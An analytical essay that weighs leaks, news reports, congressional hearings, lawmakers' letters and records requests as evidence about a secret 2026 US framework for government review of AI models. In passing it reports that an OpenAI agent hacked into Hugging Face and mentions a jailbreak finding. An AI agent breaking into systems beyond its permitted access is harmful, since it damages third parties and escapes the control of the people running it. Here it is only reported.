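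A leaked draft can therefore show how a policy is structured, but it is poor evidence of any term still in dispute. Companies were already trying to reduce the number that changed, so a careful reader in May could have guessed that it was the part of the text most likely to change. This is only one case, and the two versions were less than two weeks apart. The draft also could not show whether Trump would sign anything, since he turned it down on the day of the planned ceremony. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, was suitably careful in writing that the leak let readers know "roughly what was on the table".

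The reports that the White House called speculation were right about the 90 days and broadly right about the rest. If a spokesperson calls a future report speculation, outsiders have little reason to trust it less.

### Who described the finished framework

In August the White House gave leakers less material. It held staff-level meetings on Tuesday 4 August to explain the framework to companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those attending. Accounts began to reach the press almost immediately.

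Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* has the most detail. It attributes the definition of a covered model to "multiple sources briefed on meetings held at the White House", which could include both people who attended and people who heard about the meetings from a colleague. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who asked not to be named because they were revealing private conversations. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing, but takes much of its account of the framework from "reports" and from Axios.

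A month later, on 9 September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reported that the administration had shared a draft with companies, which sent back edits. At the August meeting, the administration presented the final version but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies were "essentially relying on memory". Some may still have had the draft, which would help with wording, but a source could also mix up the two versions, as reporters did with the order.

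The table shows how well each main claim is supported.

| Claim | Who reported it, and from whom | How the sources knew | Could the reports share one origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models are closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk | Axios in August, from several people; Nolan repeats it from "reports" | Briefed on the 4 August meetings | Yes; Nolan adds no new source |
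| The last two terms have no clear definition | Axios in August; Nolan, from one person; Axios in September, from several people | The meetings, and possibly later dealings with officials | Partly |
| Open-weight models are exempt | Axios in August; Dahlkamp and colleagues, from three people; Nolan, from "sources familiar with the process" | The meetings and private conversations | Yes, though two newsrooms had sources of their own |
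| During a review, access is limited, storage is secure and logs record who uses the model | Axios in August; Nolan credits Axios for part of it | Probably the meetings | Yes; only one original report |
| Officials from several agencies carry out the review | Axios in August; Nolan repeats it | Probably the meetings | Yes; only one original report |
| Developers should submit models close to launch | Axios in August, from "people familiar with the discussions"; Nolan repeats it | Spoken advice at the meetings | Yes; only one original report |
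| Companies have no process for reporting incidents publicly | Axios in September, from an unstated number of people | The final version, recalled from memory | Yes; only one original report |

### How much each claim can bear

The exemption for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has the best support. Axios and Politico both found people to confirm it, although the same people may have spoken to both. All of them probably learned of it from the same meetings. This shared origin does little to weaken their accounts of what officials showed the companies, because several people who read the same page can correct each other's memories. But they count as one source on how the government will actually treat open models, since they all heard one presentation.

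Axios also reported the approximate wording, that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models "once they've been released". That is narrower than a full exemption. A developer planning to publish a model's weights might still want a government review beforehand, and Nolan found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could ask for one. The restriction clause alone doesn't settle this, but the definition covers only closed-source models, which suggests that they could not.

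Commentators soon offered reasons for the exemption. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, called the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never suited to Chinese open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition. Their explanations make the exemption easier to believe, but both men were interpreting the leak rather than confirming it.

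The claim about secure handling is ambiguous. Axios reported that during the 30-day review "employees would be limited from accessing models", without specifying whose employees. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a striking rule because it would stop a company from using its unreleased model while the government studied it. The word could also refer to government employees, and the signed order supports that reading. Its conditions for government access include "insider-risk" protection, a term quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Insider risk is the danger that someone with permission to use a system will steal or leak it. Limiting which officials can open the model and logging who does are ordinary protections against that danger. Axios mentions the secure storage and the logs right after the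 limit on employees, so the government reading is more likely, but a clearer statement from a source could overturn it.

The advice to submit models close to launch may not be in the framework. Axios wrote that officials "encouraged" it at the meetings, which suggests they gave it orally. Nolan added that this was roughly how things already worked in July. Submitting late means reviewers see nearly the same model that the public will get, but it leaves a developer little time to fix a problem without moving its launch date. The advice also fits poorly with the order, which lets developers ask about models still under development. Officials can change spoken advice without telling anyone outside the room, so this claim could go out of date faster than any other in the table.

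The claim that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents is harder to judge, because a source who doesn't remember a rule may have forgotten it or never read that page. Two things make the claim more credible than most reports of an absence. First, Axios published it after an OpenAI agent had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so company staff had good reason to think hard about what the framework required. Second, when Axios asked, a White House official said only that work with industry on "the implementation of the framework" was continuing. The official would have gained by pointing to a reporting rule if they could. Even if the claim is right, the framework could still require companies to tell the government privately about incidents.

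The reports differ on whether the August text was final. Officials had called the framework complete the day before the meetings, but Forlini described what they showed as "the current draft" and could not tell whether the work was finished. In September, Axios called it the "final copy". The September comment about implementation is consistent with a text that was finished but had unfinished procedures. If the text was still changing in August, every claim in the table has the same weakness as the 90-day figure in May.

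Accounts of the meetings also differ. Forlini's sources said several large companies and various smaller ones attended, while Nolan's source said only a handful were in the briefing room. Both could be right if the White House held several sessions, and Axios did refer to "meetings" in the plural. In that case, the sources may have heard slightly different presentations, and agreement between them would be somewhat stronger evidence than agreement between people who sat in the same room.

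### Why people talk to reporters

A source's motive affects which claims come out and how they sound, even when the claims are true. Companies still bargaining over the order had a reason to talk in May. A company that wanted 14 days benefited if the public argued about 90, and the first accounts focused on the 90 days. Some of them paid less attention to the clause that made the scheme voluntary, although Gizmodo noted that earlier leaks had mentioned it. Leaks made during bargaining tend to be accurate about the disputed term but omit the concessions around it.

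Whoever released the full draft may have wanted the opposite. By then Trump had turned it down. Politico reported, according to Gizmodo's summary, that his adviser David Sacks had told him reviews could slow innovation and a voluntary scheme might become mandatory. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to sign. A supporter of the order could have released the text to show how little it demanded, and Lawfare described it as "about as mild an intervention as a serious government response" could be. An opponent could have released it to make the order harder to revive. The text was genuine either way, so the leaker's motive mattered much less than it does for a spoken summary.

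Companies that the White House did not invite in August had a different complaint. Semafor reported industry concern that firms outside the briefings might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Nolan described smaller and open-source developers who feared customers would come to prefer closed models with the government's approval. Such firms benefit from presenting the framework as vague and tilted toward large rivals. They are also the least likely to have seen it, so although they know first-hand that they were excluded, their account of the rules is second-hand.

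The invited companies also had their own interests. One source told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which gives them a reason to keep criticism anonymous and mild. A company that objects to an unclear rule may talk to a reporter in the hope that coverage will push officials to clarify it, but a company that benefits from the vagueness has no reason to. So outsiders will hear more about the framework's gaps than about the parts that work.

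Officials sometimes leak a plan to see who objects, and can disown it if the reaction is bad. They also have a reason to leak a harsher version than they expect to adopt, so that the real one looks moderate. A fall from 90 days to 30 could result from that tactic or, at least as plausibly, from ordinary bargaining, and nothing in the reporting shows that officials planned it. The tactic is a poor explanation for the August leaks, because the White House had declared the framework complete by then. Officials also leak to make themselves look better. In two officials' account of how the order was revived, senior aides persuaded a reluctant president that he could not put off a framework forever. This account flatters the aides, so an outsider should ask whether others who were present would agree with it.

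These motives also make the reports of an open-weight exemption more credible, because people with such different interests had little reason to invent the same one. Developers of closed models could resent it, while developers of open models could welcome it or, like some of Nolan's sources, fear it. The complaint that key terms are undefined is less credible on this count, since it would suit almost everyone who makes it.

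### Is the definition loose, or have the sources not seen it?

The sharpest version of that complaint came from a source who spoke to Axios in September. The source said the government's definition amounted to telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one, "you know what I mean". Read literally, this means there is no rule for which models are covered, and companies and officials settle it between themselves.

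The order suggests that the framework might instead use broad words because the exact ones are secret. Under the order, the threshold comes from the classified benchmark, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the same interpretation. A precise pass mark could therefore exist in a document that company policy staff have no clearance to read.

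The sources' complaint hardly helps to choose between these readings. Suppose there is a 95% chance that such sources would report no clear definition if no threshold existed, and an 80% chance if one existed but they had not seen it. I invented these numbers, but any reasonable ones will be close together. With a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, an outsider who had thought the two readings equally likely would now give the loose one a probability of about 54%.

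The wording of the reported definition is more informative. Unless the sources described it badly, the three-part definition can't simply be a public paraphrase of a secret pass mark. A test of hacking ability can't reveal whether a developer will publish a model's weights, so officials must have added the closed-source condition as a matter of policy. A model could count as "state of the art" in August and no longer qualify by December with the same score, because rivals had released better ones. "National security risk" is also broader than the cyber capabilities the order tells agencies to measure.

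The September story gives another reason to doubt that everything precise is classified. Its sources also did not know how a company should approach the government or who would have access to its model. A secret pass mark would not explain either gap. A company needs to know whom to contact before its model can be tested.

Both readings could be partly right. Developers may use the broad wording to decide when to get in touch, and the classified benchmark may then determine whether the model is covered. That would fit the order's provision for questions about unfinished models. This arrangement is the most likely, though the evidence for it comes mostly from the order's text, not the leaks. In practice, "loose" would then mean different things for different companies. A large developer could resolve any doubt by asking, but a company that nobody had invited would not know whether it had a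 reason to ask, or whom to ask.

A source with clearance could settle much of this without revealing the threshold, by confirming that a fixed one exists and that the NSA applies it the same way to every developer. A developer could also do so by disclosing that it had submitted a leading closed model and learned that the model was not covered. More statements from the current sources that the definition is unclear won't settle it.

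### A report that the government has rejected models

The boldest claim about the reviews came on 6 December, when VandeHei (2026) wrote in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei added that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

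If this means that officials have stopped models the public has never heard of, the reviews are much stronger than "voluntary" suggests. But VandeHei describes no sources for the claim beyond a week of conversations in Washington and San Francisco, and names no model, date or legal power. "Several" could also refer to the three models already publicly known to have been held back in June: Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

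VandeHei's phrase "than publicly known" suggests he is referring to something new, so the article should make outsiders think it more likely that unreported interventions have happened, but it doesn't let them estimate how many. The article is consistent with the August report that officials from several agencies conduct reviews, because the NSA could do most of the testing while a wider group decides what to do. The name of one unreleased model, or an account from a developer whose launch the government had stopped, would be stronger evidence than more reports that there were "several".

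### The reported request to pause cryptography research

Three days earlier, The New York Times had reported another intervention by the NSA, this one concerning research rather than the review of models for release. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the newspaper cited people familiar with the matter who said the NSA had asked the two companies weeks before to halt research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. The agency had also asked them to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with it. At the time of the report, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. Unlike the August leaks, however, the report soon drew detailed statements from the companies and the government.

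The NSA had already said publicly on 2 December that leading AI companies had told it of "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The discoveries gave the agency a motive to ask for a pause, but its statement did not show that it had asked for one.

Other leaks that week concerned the seriousness of the discoveries and the companies' response. Two people told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. The Information reported that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI may have been complying with a request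 from the NSA, but his instruction is equally consistent with the company acting on its own fears.

On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported these to the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They did not mention a request to pause.

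The statement supports the reported contact with the government and shows that the companies had limited some activity themselves, but it doesn't settle the central claim. It also makes a complete halt less likely, because the companies wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they defended the practice. Their restrictions apply to access, publication and help with new attacks, which is different from ending the research.

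The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read this as a rejection of calls to restrict American companies' research. The passage is mild evidence that someone had suggested slowing down, since companies seldom argue against a proposal that nobody has made. It doesn't show that the suggestion came from the NSA. The Times story was already public and Goldwasser had answered such proposals in print, so the companies could have been replying to that debate.

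The companies' silence about a pause is not a denial. They wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the companies and the administration as issuing coordinated statements to calm the public after a week of alarm. An unnamed US official told the same reporters that "bank accounts are not being drained", a reassurance the government clearly wanted to spread. If the NSA had made the request, both sides might have agreed to leave it out. If it had not, the companies could have said so and ended the story, although they might not have wanted to contradict a newspaper on a matter they could discuss only in part. The omission is therefore, at most, slight evidence for the report.

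VandeHei's article the next day repeated that the administration had asked laboratories to pause, and added that it was unclear whether all of them had. It also included details missing from Faisal's account of the Times report, such as Google's smaller part in the disclosures and officials' fear that China could steal the work, which suggest that VandeHei had his own sources. But he could still have taken the pause from the earlier story, so his article is weaker evidence of it than a fully independent report would be.

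On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the claim that it had asked companies to pause. This is stronger evidence against the leak than the companies' silence, because the agency would know whether it had made the request and would risk embarrassment if a written one appeared. But the NSA could truthfully say that it isn't slowing AI even if it had asked two companies to move one line of research to a small team. Such a request would be much harder to reconcile with a flat statement that no official had asked either company to pause or limit cryptography work.

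## What can be learned from hearings and congressional inquiries?

Congressional testimony can be stronger evidence than a spokesperson's statement, because officials who knowingly lie to Congress risk prison, while those who mislead reporters generally commit no crime. The NSA disputed the report about cryptography research through the press, but a congressional committee can ask an official the same question. The value of the answer depends largely on how Congress asks.

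### Who has to answer

Congress has four main ways of questioning officials and companies.

| Instrument | Who must respond | Penalty for a false answer | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hearing | Anyone the committee subpoenas; an invited witness can decline | Up to five years in prison for a knowing lie | Everything the witness says |
| Closed briefing | Usually nobody, since officials attend by agreement | The same, if it is part of a committee's inquiry | At most, that it took place and who came |
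| Written questions before or after a hearing | The witness or nominee, by custom | The same | The answers, sometimes months later |
| Letter from individual members | Nobody | Often none | The letter, and the reply if either side releases it |

Perjury law covers sworn testimony. A separate law on false statements also covers unsworn answers, but in Congress it mostly applies to inquiries made under a committee's authority, so it may not cover a reply to a few senators who write on their own behalf. Under either law, prosecutors must show that the speaker knew the answer was false. In Bronston v. United States (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads by avoiding the question. A witness with something to hide therefore has good reason to give a true but evasive answer, so outsiders should compare the answer with the question word by word.

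If a witness ignores a subpoena, the House or Senate can refer the witness to the Justice Department for contempt, but the department rarely prosecutes officials of the administration it serves. A subpoena also normally needs the support of the committee's majority. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, so the Democrats who wrote most of that year's letters about model reviews could not force anyone to reply.

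Outsiders learn the least from closed briefings, because members who attend may not repeat classified information. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can punish them, so a member alarmed by a briefing tends only to hint at the reason.

Written answers are usually the most carefully worded, because lawyers and other agencies check them first, but they can be slow to appear. The printed record of a September 2025 hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, includes written answers to five senators and has a production date of 9 February 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). At that pace, written answers from a July 2026 hearing would reach print around the end of the year.

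### The secret reading of Section 215

A surveillance programme exposed in 2013 shows how far outsiders can trust public testimony about secret programmes. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a counter-terrorism law passed in 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court to order businesses to hand over records relevant to an investigation. From 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that phone records could be "relevant" in bulk, because investigators might need to search them all to find a terrorist's contacts. Phone companies then gave the NSA daily records of who had called whom, when and for how long. The government kept this interpretation of the law secret, although the statute itself was public.

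In 2009 a Justice Department official told a House subcommittee that Section 215 of the Patriot Act supported a sensitive collection programme, about which many members had received briefings. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, knew about the programme from classified briefings. In May 2011 he told the Senate that when Americans learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Mark Udall, another Democrat on the committee, gave similar warnings.

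On 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden questioned James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, in an open hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The NSA's director had publicly denied holding "dossiers" on millions of people, and Wyden said that after a dozen years on the committee he didn't really know what a dossier was in that context. He asked Clapper to answer yes or no on whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden pressed him, Clapper said "not wittingly" and that the agency might collect some data inadvertently.

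On 5 June The Guardian published a secret court order that required a Verizon company to hand over all its customers' call records daily. Clapper first told NBC that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He then wrote to the committee that the answer was "clearly erroneous", and later said he had been thinking of a different programme. Wyden said his office had sent Clapper the question a day in advance and offered him a chance to correct the answer afterwards. Prosecutors never charged Clapper, and the time limit for doing so passed in 2018.

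Before June 2013, a careful listener could have concluded that the government was reading Section 215 much more broadly than the public did. Wyden and Udall had access to the classified information, named the statute, and would have looked foolish if the truth had turned out to be unremarkable. The Justice Department official had no obvious reason to invent a programme. A listener could also have guessed that the programme involved large numbers of people, because USA Today had reported in 2006 that phone companies were giving the NSA the call records of tens of millions of Americans, though some of the companies disputed the story.

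Wyden's hints did not reveal what kind of data the NSA was collecting. Soon after his speech, Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute argued that the secret probably involved tracking phones' locations. That was a sensible guess, since Wyden was campaigning on location tracking at the time, but the order published in 2013 was for call records. Wyden's warnings would have sounded the same in either case, so they gave outsiders almost no evidence for one explanation over the other.

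Clapper's denial deserved less weight than it appeared to. He could not say yes without revealing a classified programme, and declining to answer in public would have sounded like a yes. Suppose a listener initially thought mass collection was as likely to exist as not. Suppose also, using invented figures, that Wyden was ten times as likely to ask such a precise question if it existed, and Clapper three times as likely to say no if it did not. The odds would then be about 3.3 to 1 in favour of mass collection, or 77%. Wyden's question was better evidence than Clapper's answer because Wyden had already seen the classified facts.

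People remember this case because the hints were right. Nobody counts the ominous warnings from lawmakers that proved unfounded, so a ratio of ten may be too high. The lawmaker's committee also matters. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share a classified description of the programme with the rest of the House, so many members who voted to renew the law may have known little more about the programme than a newspaper reader did.

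### What officials told Congress in 2026

Hearings in 2026 revealed little about how the government reviews AI models. The most useful exchange came on 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testified to the Senate Finance Committee. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. According to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), Bessent replied that the only difference was a tighter deadline for setting up the software vulnerability clearinghouse, 30 days instead of 90. Warner answered that the draft had been "stronger than strictly voluntary" and moved on.

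The leaked draft does not fully support either man's account. Between that draft and the signed order, the government's maximum time with a model fell from 90 days to 30. This was the change companies had fought hardest for, but Bessent left it out, so someone who relied only on his testimony would have missed it. He may have confused two time limits that involved the same numbers. The draft doesn't match Warner's description either, because it was just as voluntary as the signed order. But the order went through several versions, so his remark is modest evidence that a stricter one once existed.

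In a House hearing the same day, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin why CISA was not running the clearinghouse. Mullin said the biggest threats from AI were "through financial gain", which made the Treasury a natural lead. The public might not otherwise have heard this reason, but it does not concern the review of models.

Kratsios had the best opportunity to explain the reviews. He was the only witness at a House Science Committee hearing on 22 July, six weeks after The Wall Street Journal reported the pause in CAISI's publications and ten days before the framework was due. But the hearing's charter, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), shows that the committee had called the hearing to discuss the 2027 budget. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law, asked whether the center had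 enough money. "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," Kratsios replied, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The article mentions no question about the reported pause or the framework.

Kratsios told Obernolte that CAISI needed to recruit people for "the important work of testing and evaluation of these models". That suggests the White House still saw testing as part of CAISI's job, seven weeks after an order that did not mention it. In January, GovExec (2026) had quoted him describing a role for CAISI in "promulgating advanced metrology on model evaluation", meaning measurement methods that industry could use. CAISI was already testing models in January, so the two remarks probably differ because Kratsios was answering different questions, not because CAISI had shifted from writing methods to running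 tests.

Other hearings had no official to question. Nextgov's *Warren seeks admin leadership to testify on AI policy* (2026) reported that only industry experts were due to testify at a Senate Banking Committee AI hearing scheduled for June, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as well. At a Senate Commerce hearing in late July, Senator Maria Cantwell questioned Asad Ramzanali, a Vanderbilt University policy expert, about government testing before release. The committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* quotes him arguing for a stricter system because the risks are "not commensurate with a self-certification voluntary regime", but he was not there to describe the existing one.

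OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to a Senate hearing on 30 September about attacks by AI agents, according to Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it. Little can be inferred from his refusal. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, noted that an advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident the day before, and most lawyers would tell a client in that position not to attend. For a hearing on AI and encryption on 10 December, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* listed four witnesses, none from the NSA, OpenAI or Anthropic, the organisations that knew most about the newly discovered weaknesses.

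### Reading a nominee's written answers

Jay Clayton's written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee show how to read careful wording. Trump had nominated Clayton as Director of National Intelligence, and he answered more than 200 written questions before his July hearing, according to the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton. By October, Clayton was also chairing the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence.

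In one of the questions that the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) published, Wyden asked whether Clayton would support the "declassification and public release" of legal interpretations that were inconsistent with the public's understanding of the law, the problem that Section 215 had exposed. Clayton promised to share significant interpretations "in accordance with Section 510 of the National Security Act". That section requires agencies to notify the congressional intelligence committees, so Clayton did not promise the public anything. Two questions later, Wyden asked whether he would keep posting a set of surveillance procedures online, along with any changes and significant interpretations, and Clayton answered "Yes." His plain yes to publication there makes it more likely that he chose the narrower answer deliberately. The exchange doesn't show that a secret interpretation exists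 for AI reviews, because Wyden has been asking about secret law for years and the question did not mention AI.

Warner asked Clayton to commit to a "robust test and evaluation regime" for the AI that intelligence agencies use themselves. Clayton wrote, "Yes; consistent with applicable law and policy." A hurried reader could mistake this for a pledge about reviewing new models.

Clayton's later answers show the risk of reading too much into a refusal. None of the 35 questions in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026) concerned model reviews. In many of his replies, Clayton said he could not comment because he was not yet in the job, or deferred to another department. When asked who had authorised subpoenas to New York Times reporters, he deferred to the Justice Department, although the answer was already public: according to one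 of the questions, the acting Attorney General had testified to authorising them himself. If Clayton had also deferred on a question about model reviews, outsiders would have learned almost nothing.

### What the letters asked

Lawmakers wrote more directly about the reviews in letters than they asked in hearings.

| Date in 2026 | From | To | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Ted Budd (Republican) | The National Cyber Director and Kratsios | Let CAISI publish its research |
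| 3 August | Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators | Six senior officials, including Bessent, Lutnick and Kratsios | Explain the criteria, legal powers, decision-makers and appeals |
| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Lutnick | Explain why officials blocked CAISI from publishing |
| Reported 6 October | Two Democratic senators | Administration officials | Explain industry's influence on the framework |
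| Released 13 October | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) and Mike Rounds (Republican) | Clayton and Kratsios | Strengthen standards and independent testing |

The letter that the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) released on 3 August is the most thorough. In it, the senators make nine requests and ask for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In the seventh request, they ask what legal powers the administration relies on when it tells a developer, "formally or informally", to modify a model, including when officials raise "the prospect of an export control or other regulatory penalty" if the developer refuses. The senators also ask how officials record such demands.

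The senators' request is specific enough to suggest that somebody told them officials had demanded changes to a model under threat. Warner and Mark Kelly, who both signed the letter, sit on the Intelligence Committee. But the senators could also have inferred it from the public facts of the Anthropic case. Their letter says the Commerce Department cited an undisclosed national security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards). The department then negotiated with the company in private for eighteen days and lifted the controls. Anyone who read that account might suspect that Anthropic had agreed to change its model in return. A company lobbyist could also have suggested the question. The request makes it somewhat more likely that officials have demanded changes under threat, but it is much weaker evidence than Wyden's warnings,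 because the senators never say they know of a secret.

The letter does not show that the five senators were unaware of the criteria. They may have heard the classified version and asked for the "public process and standards" because they wanted a version they could discuss. Wyden already knew the answer to the question he asked Clapper, and he asked it so that the public would hear the answer.

In a letter about CAISI's silence, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify three reported actions: the removal of two CAISI leaders, the removal of documents about its testing agreements with companies, and the block on its reports. The letter's footnotes cite the same Wall Street Journal article that Budd, a Republican, had relied on in June. Members of both parties treated the story as credible, but their letters rely on the same source and don't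 independently confirm it.

Outsiders can check one of Khanna's complaints without waiting for Lutnick. Khanna says in his letter that CAISI has stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration instructed it in the AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". He also cites a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, published jointly by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, that covers hacking. Since CAISI still publishes some evaluations, outsiders can compare those from before and after June to see whether the sections on censorship disappeared. This comparison would be better evidence than letters that cite the Journal.

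Khanna wanted a reply by 1 September, and the senators' 30-day deadline fell at about the same time, but neither deadline was binding. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, so the public had not seen the rules the senators asked for, although the senators may have received answers privately. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described the new letter about industry influence as part of a "sustained push for answers", which suggests that the earlier letters had not satisfied Democrats. Officials would find it hard to refuse the new letter's request on security grounds, because they could list the companies that commented on the draft and the edits they proposed without revealing the classified threshold.

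In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, Cantwell and Rounds mostly make recommendations. They ask the administration to ensure that CAISI, the national laboratories and other federal facilities can test advanced models independently. Rounds chairs the Senate's military cybersecurity subcommittee and sits on the Intelligence Committee, so he is better placed than most senators to know what the NSA can do. His signature is weak evidence that he considers the current testing inadequate. But CAISI's $10 million budget was public, so a senator with no clearance could have reached the same view.

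Lawmakers' public remarks need the same check against what was already known. In May, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools. Three weeks later, the order gave the agency the leading role in setting the threshold. Himes may have known this was coming, but he could also have been taking a side in a publicly reported debate. Defense One (2026) noted at the time that officials were reportedly debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should run the evaluations, and that the NSA had been testing Mythos.

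*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported in early December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff, who signed the August letter, has introduced a bill that would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That is the journalists' description, and the bill doesn't show that Schiff has learned anything new about the reviews. A committee with a willing majority could find out much more by subpoenaing the framework, since officials have conceded that the text may be unclassified.

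## What can records requests and lawsuits bring out?

Anyone can request the framework under FOIA, though a member of the public can't subpoena it. An agency that refuses a request may have to justify its refusal to a judge. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework in September 2026, and by the end of October the government had released almost nothing readable. But the government's refusal revealed the framework's title, date and length, and showed that officials were approving organisations for early access by late June.

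### From request to lawsuit

A requester writes to each agency that may hold the records and describes them closely enough for its staff to find them. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether to release them. A requester can also ask for expedited processing, and the agency must rule on that request within 10 calendar days. Advocacy groups and news organisations usually try to qualify by showing that their main work is informing the public and that the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing.

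The agency then searches for records, and what it finds depends heavily on the requester's wording. MuckRock's *Deepfake Technology* shows a request to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for records containing terms such as "deepfakes". The office replied that this would turn up too many irrelevant files and asked for the names of people who might have sent or received the messages. An outsider who doesn't know who worked on a confidential review, or what those people called it, can easily miss the most important files.

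The agency then decides what to withhold. FOIA has nine exemptions, and four of them matter most for AI reviews.

| Exemption | What it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified national security information | The classification must follow the government's own rules |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | The statute must cover that kind of information |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | The information must come from outside the government |
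| 5 | Drafts, internal advice, legal advice and presidential communications | In general, it does not protect a policy that an agency has adopted |

The Justice Department keeps a table of secrecy statutes that courts have considered under Exemption 3. These statutes protect information as varied as the names of employees who complain to an inspector general and the market positions of commodity traders. The NSA has one of the broadest, a 1959 law under which no other statute can force the agency to disclose its activities. A request for the NSA's test results on a model would therefore probably fail even if the results were unclassified.

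An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. If someone asked for the NSA's assessment of a particular unreleased model, admitting that the assessment existed would reveal that the agency had tested the model. Outsiders learn little from a Glomar response, because an agency that uses it consistently gives the same answer whether or not the records exist.

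A requester who loses an appeal within the agency, or gets no answer by the deadline, can sue. The agency then has to prove that each exemption it claims applies, usually with a Vaughn index (named after a 1973 case), which lists the withheld records and the reason for withholding each one. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The two sides often agree on a schedule for releasing records and ask the judge to rule only on what remains in dispute. Judges can read the withheld records in private, but they usually defer to officials about what would harm national security.

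### Which White House offices must answer

FOIA applies to agencies, which include only some White House offices. Courts decide which ones by asking whether an office has substantial authority of its own or only advises and assists the President. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that OSTP's predecessor was an agency, and OSTP now has its own FOIA rules. It received 239 requests in fiscal year 2025, according to its *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which briefed companies on the framework, also accepts that the law covers it. In March it proposed its first FOIA regulations, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).

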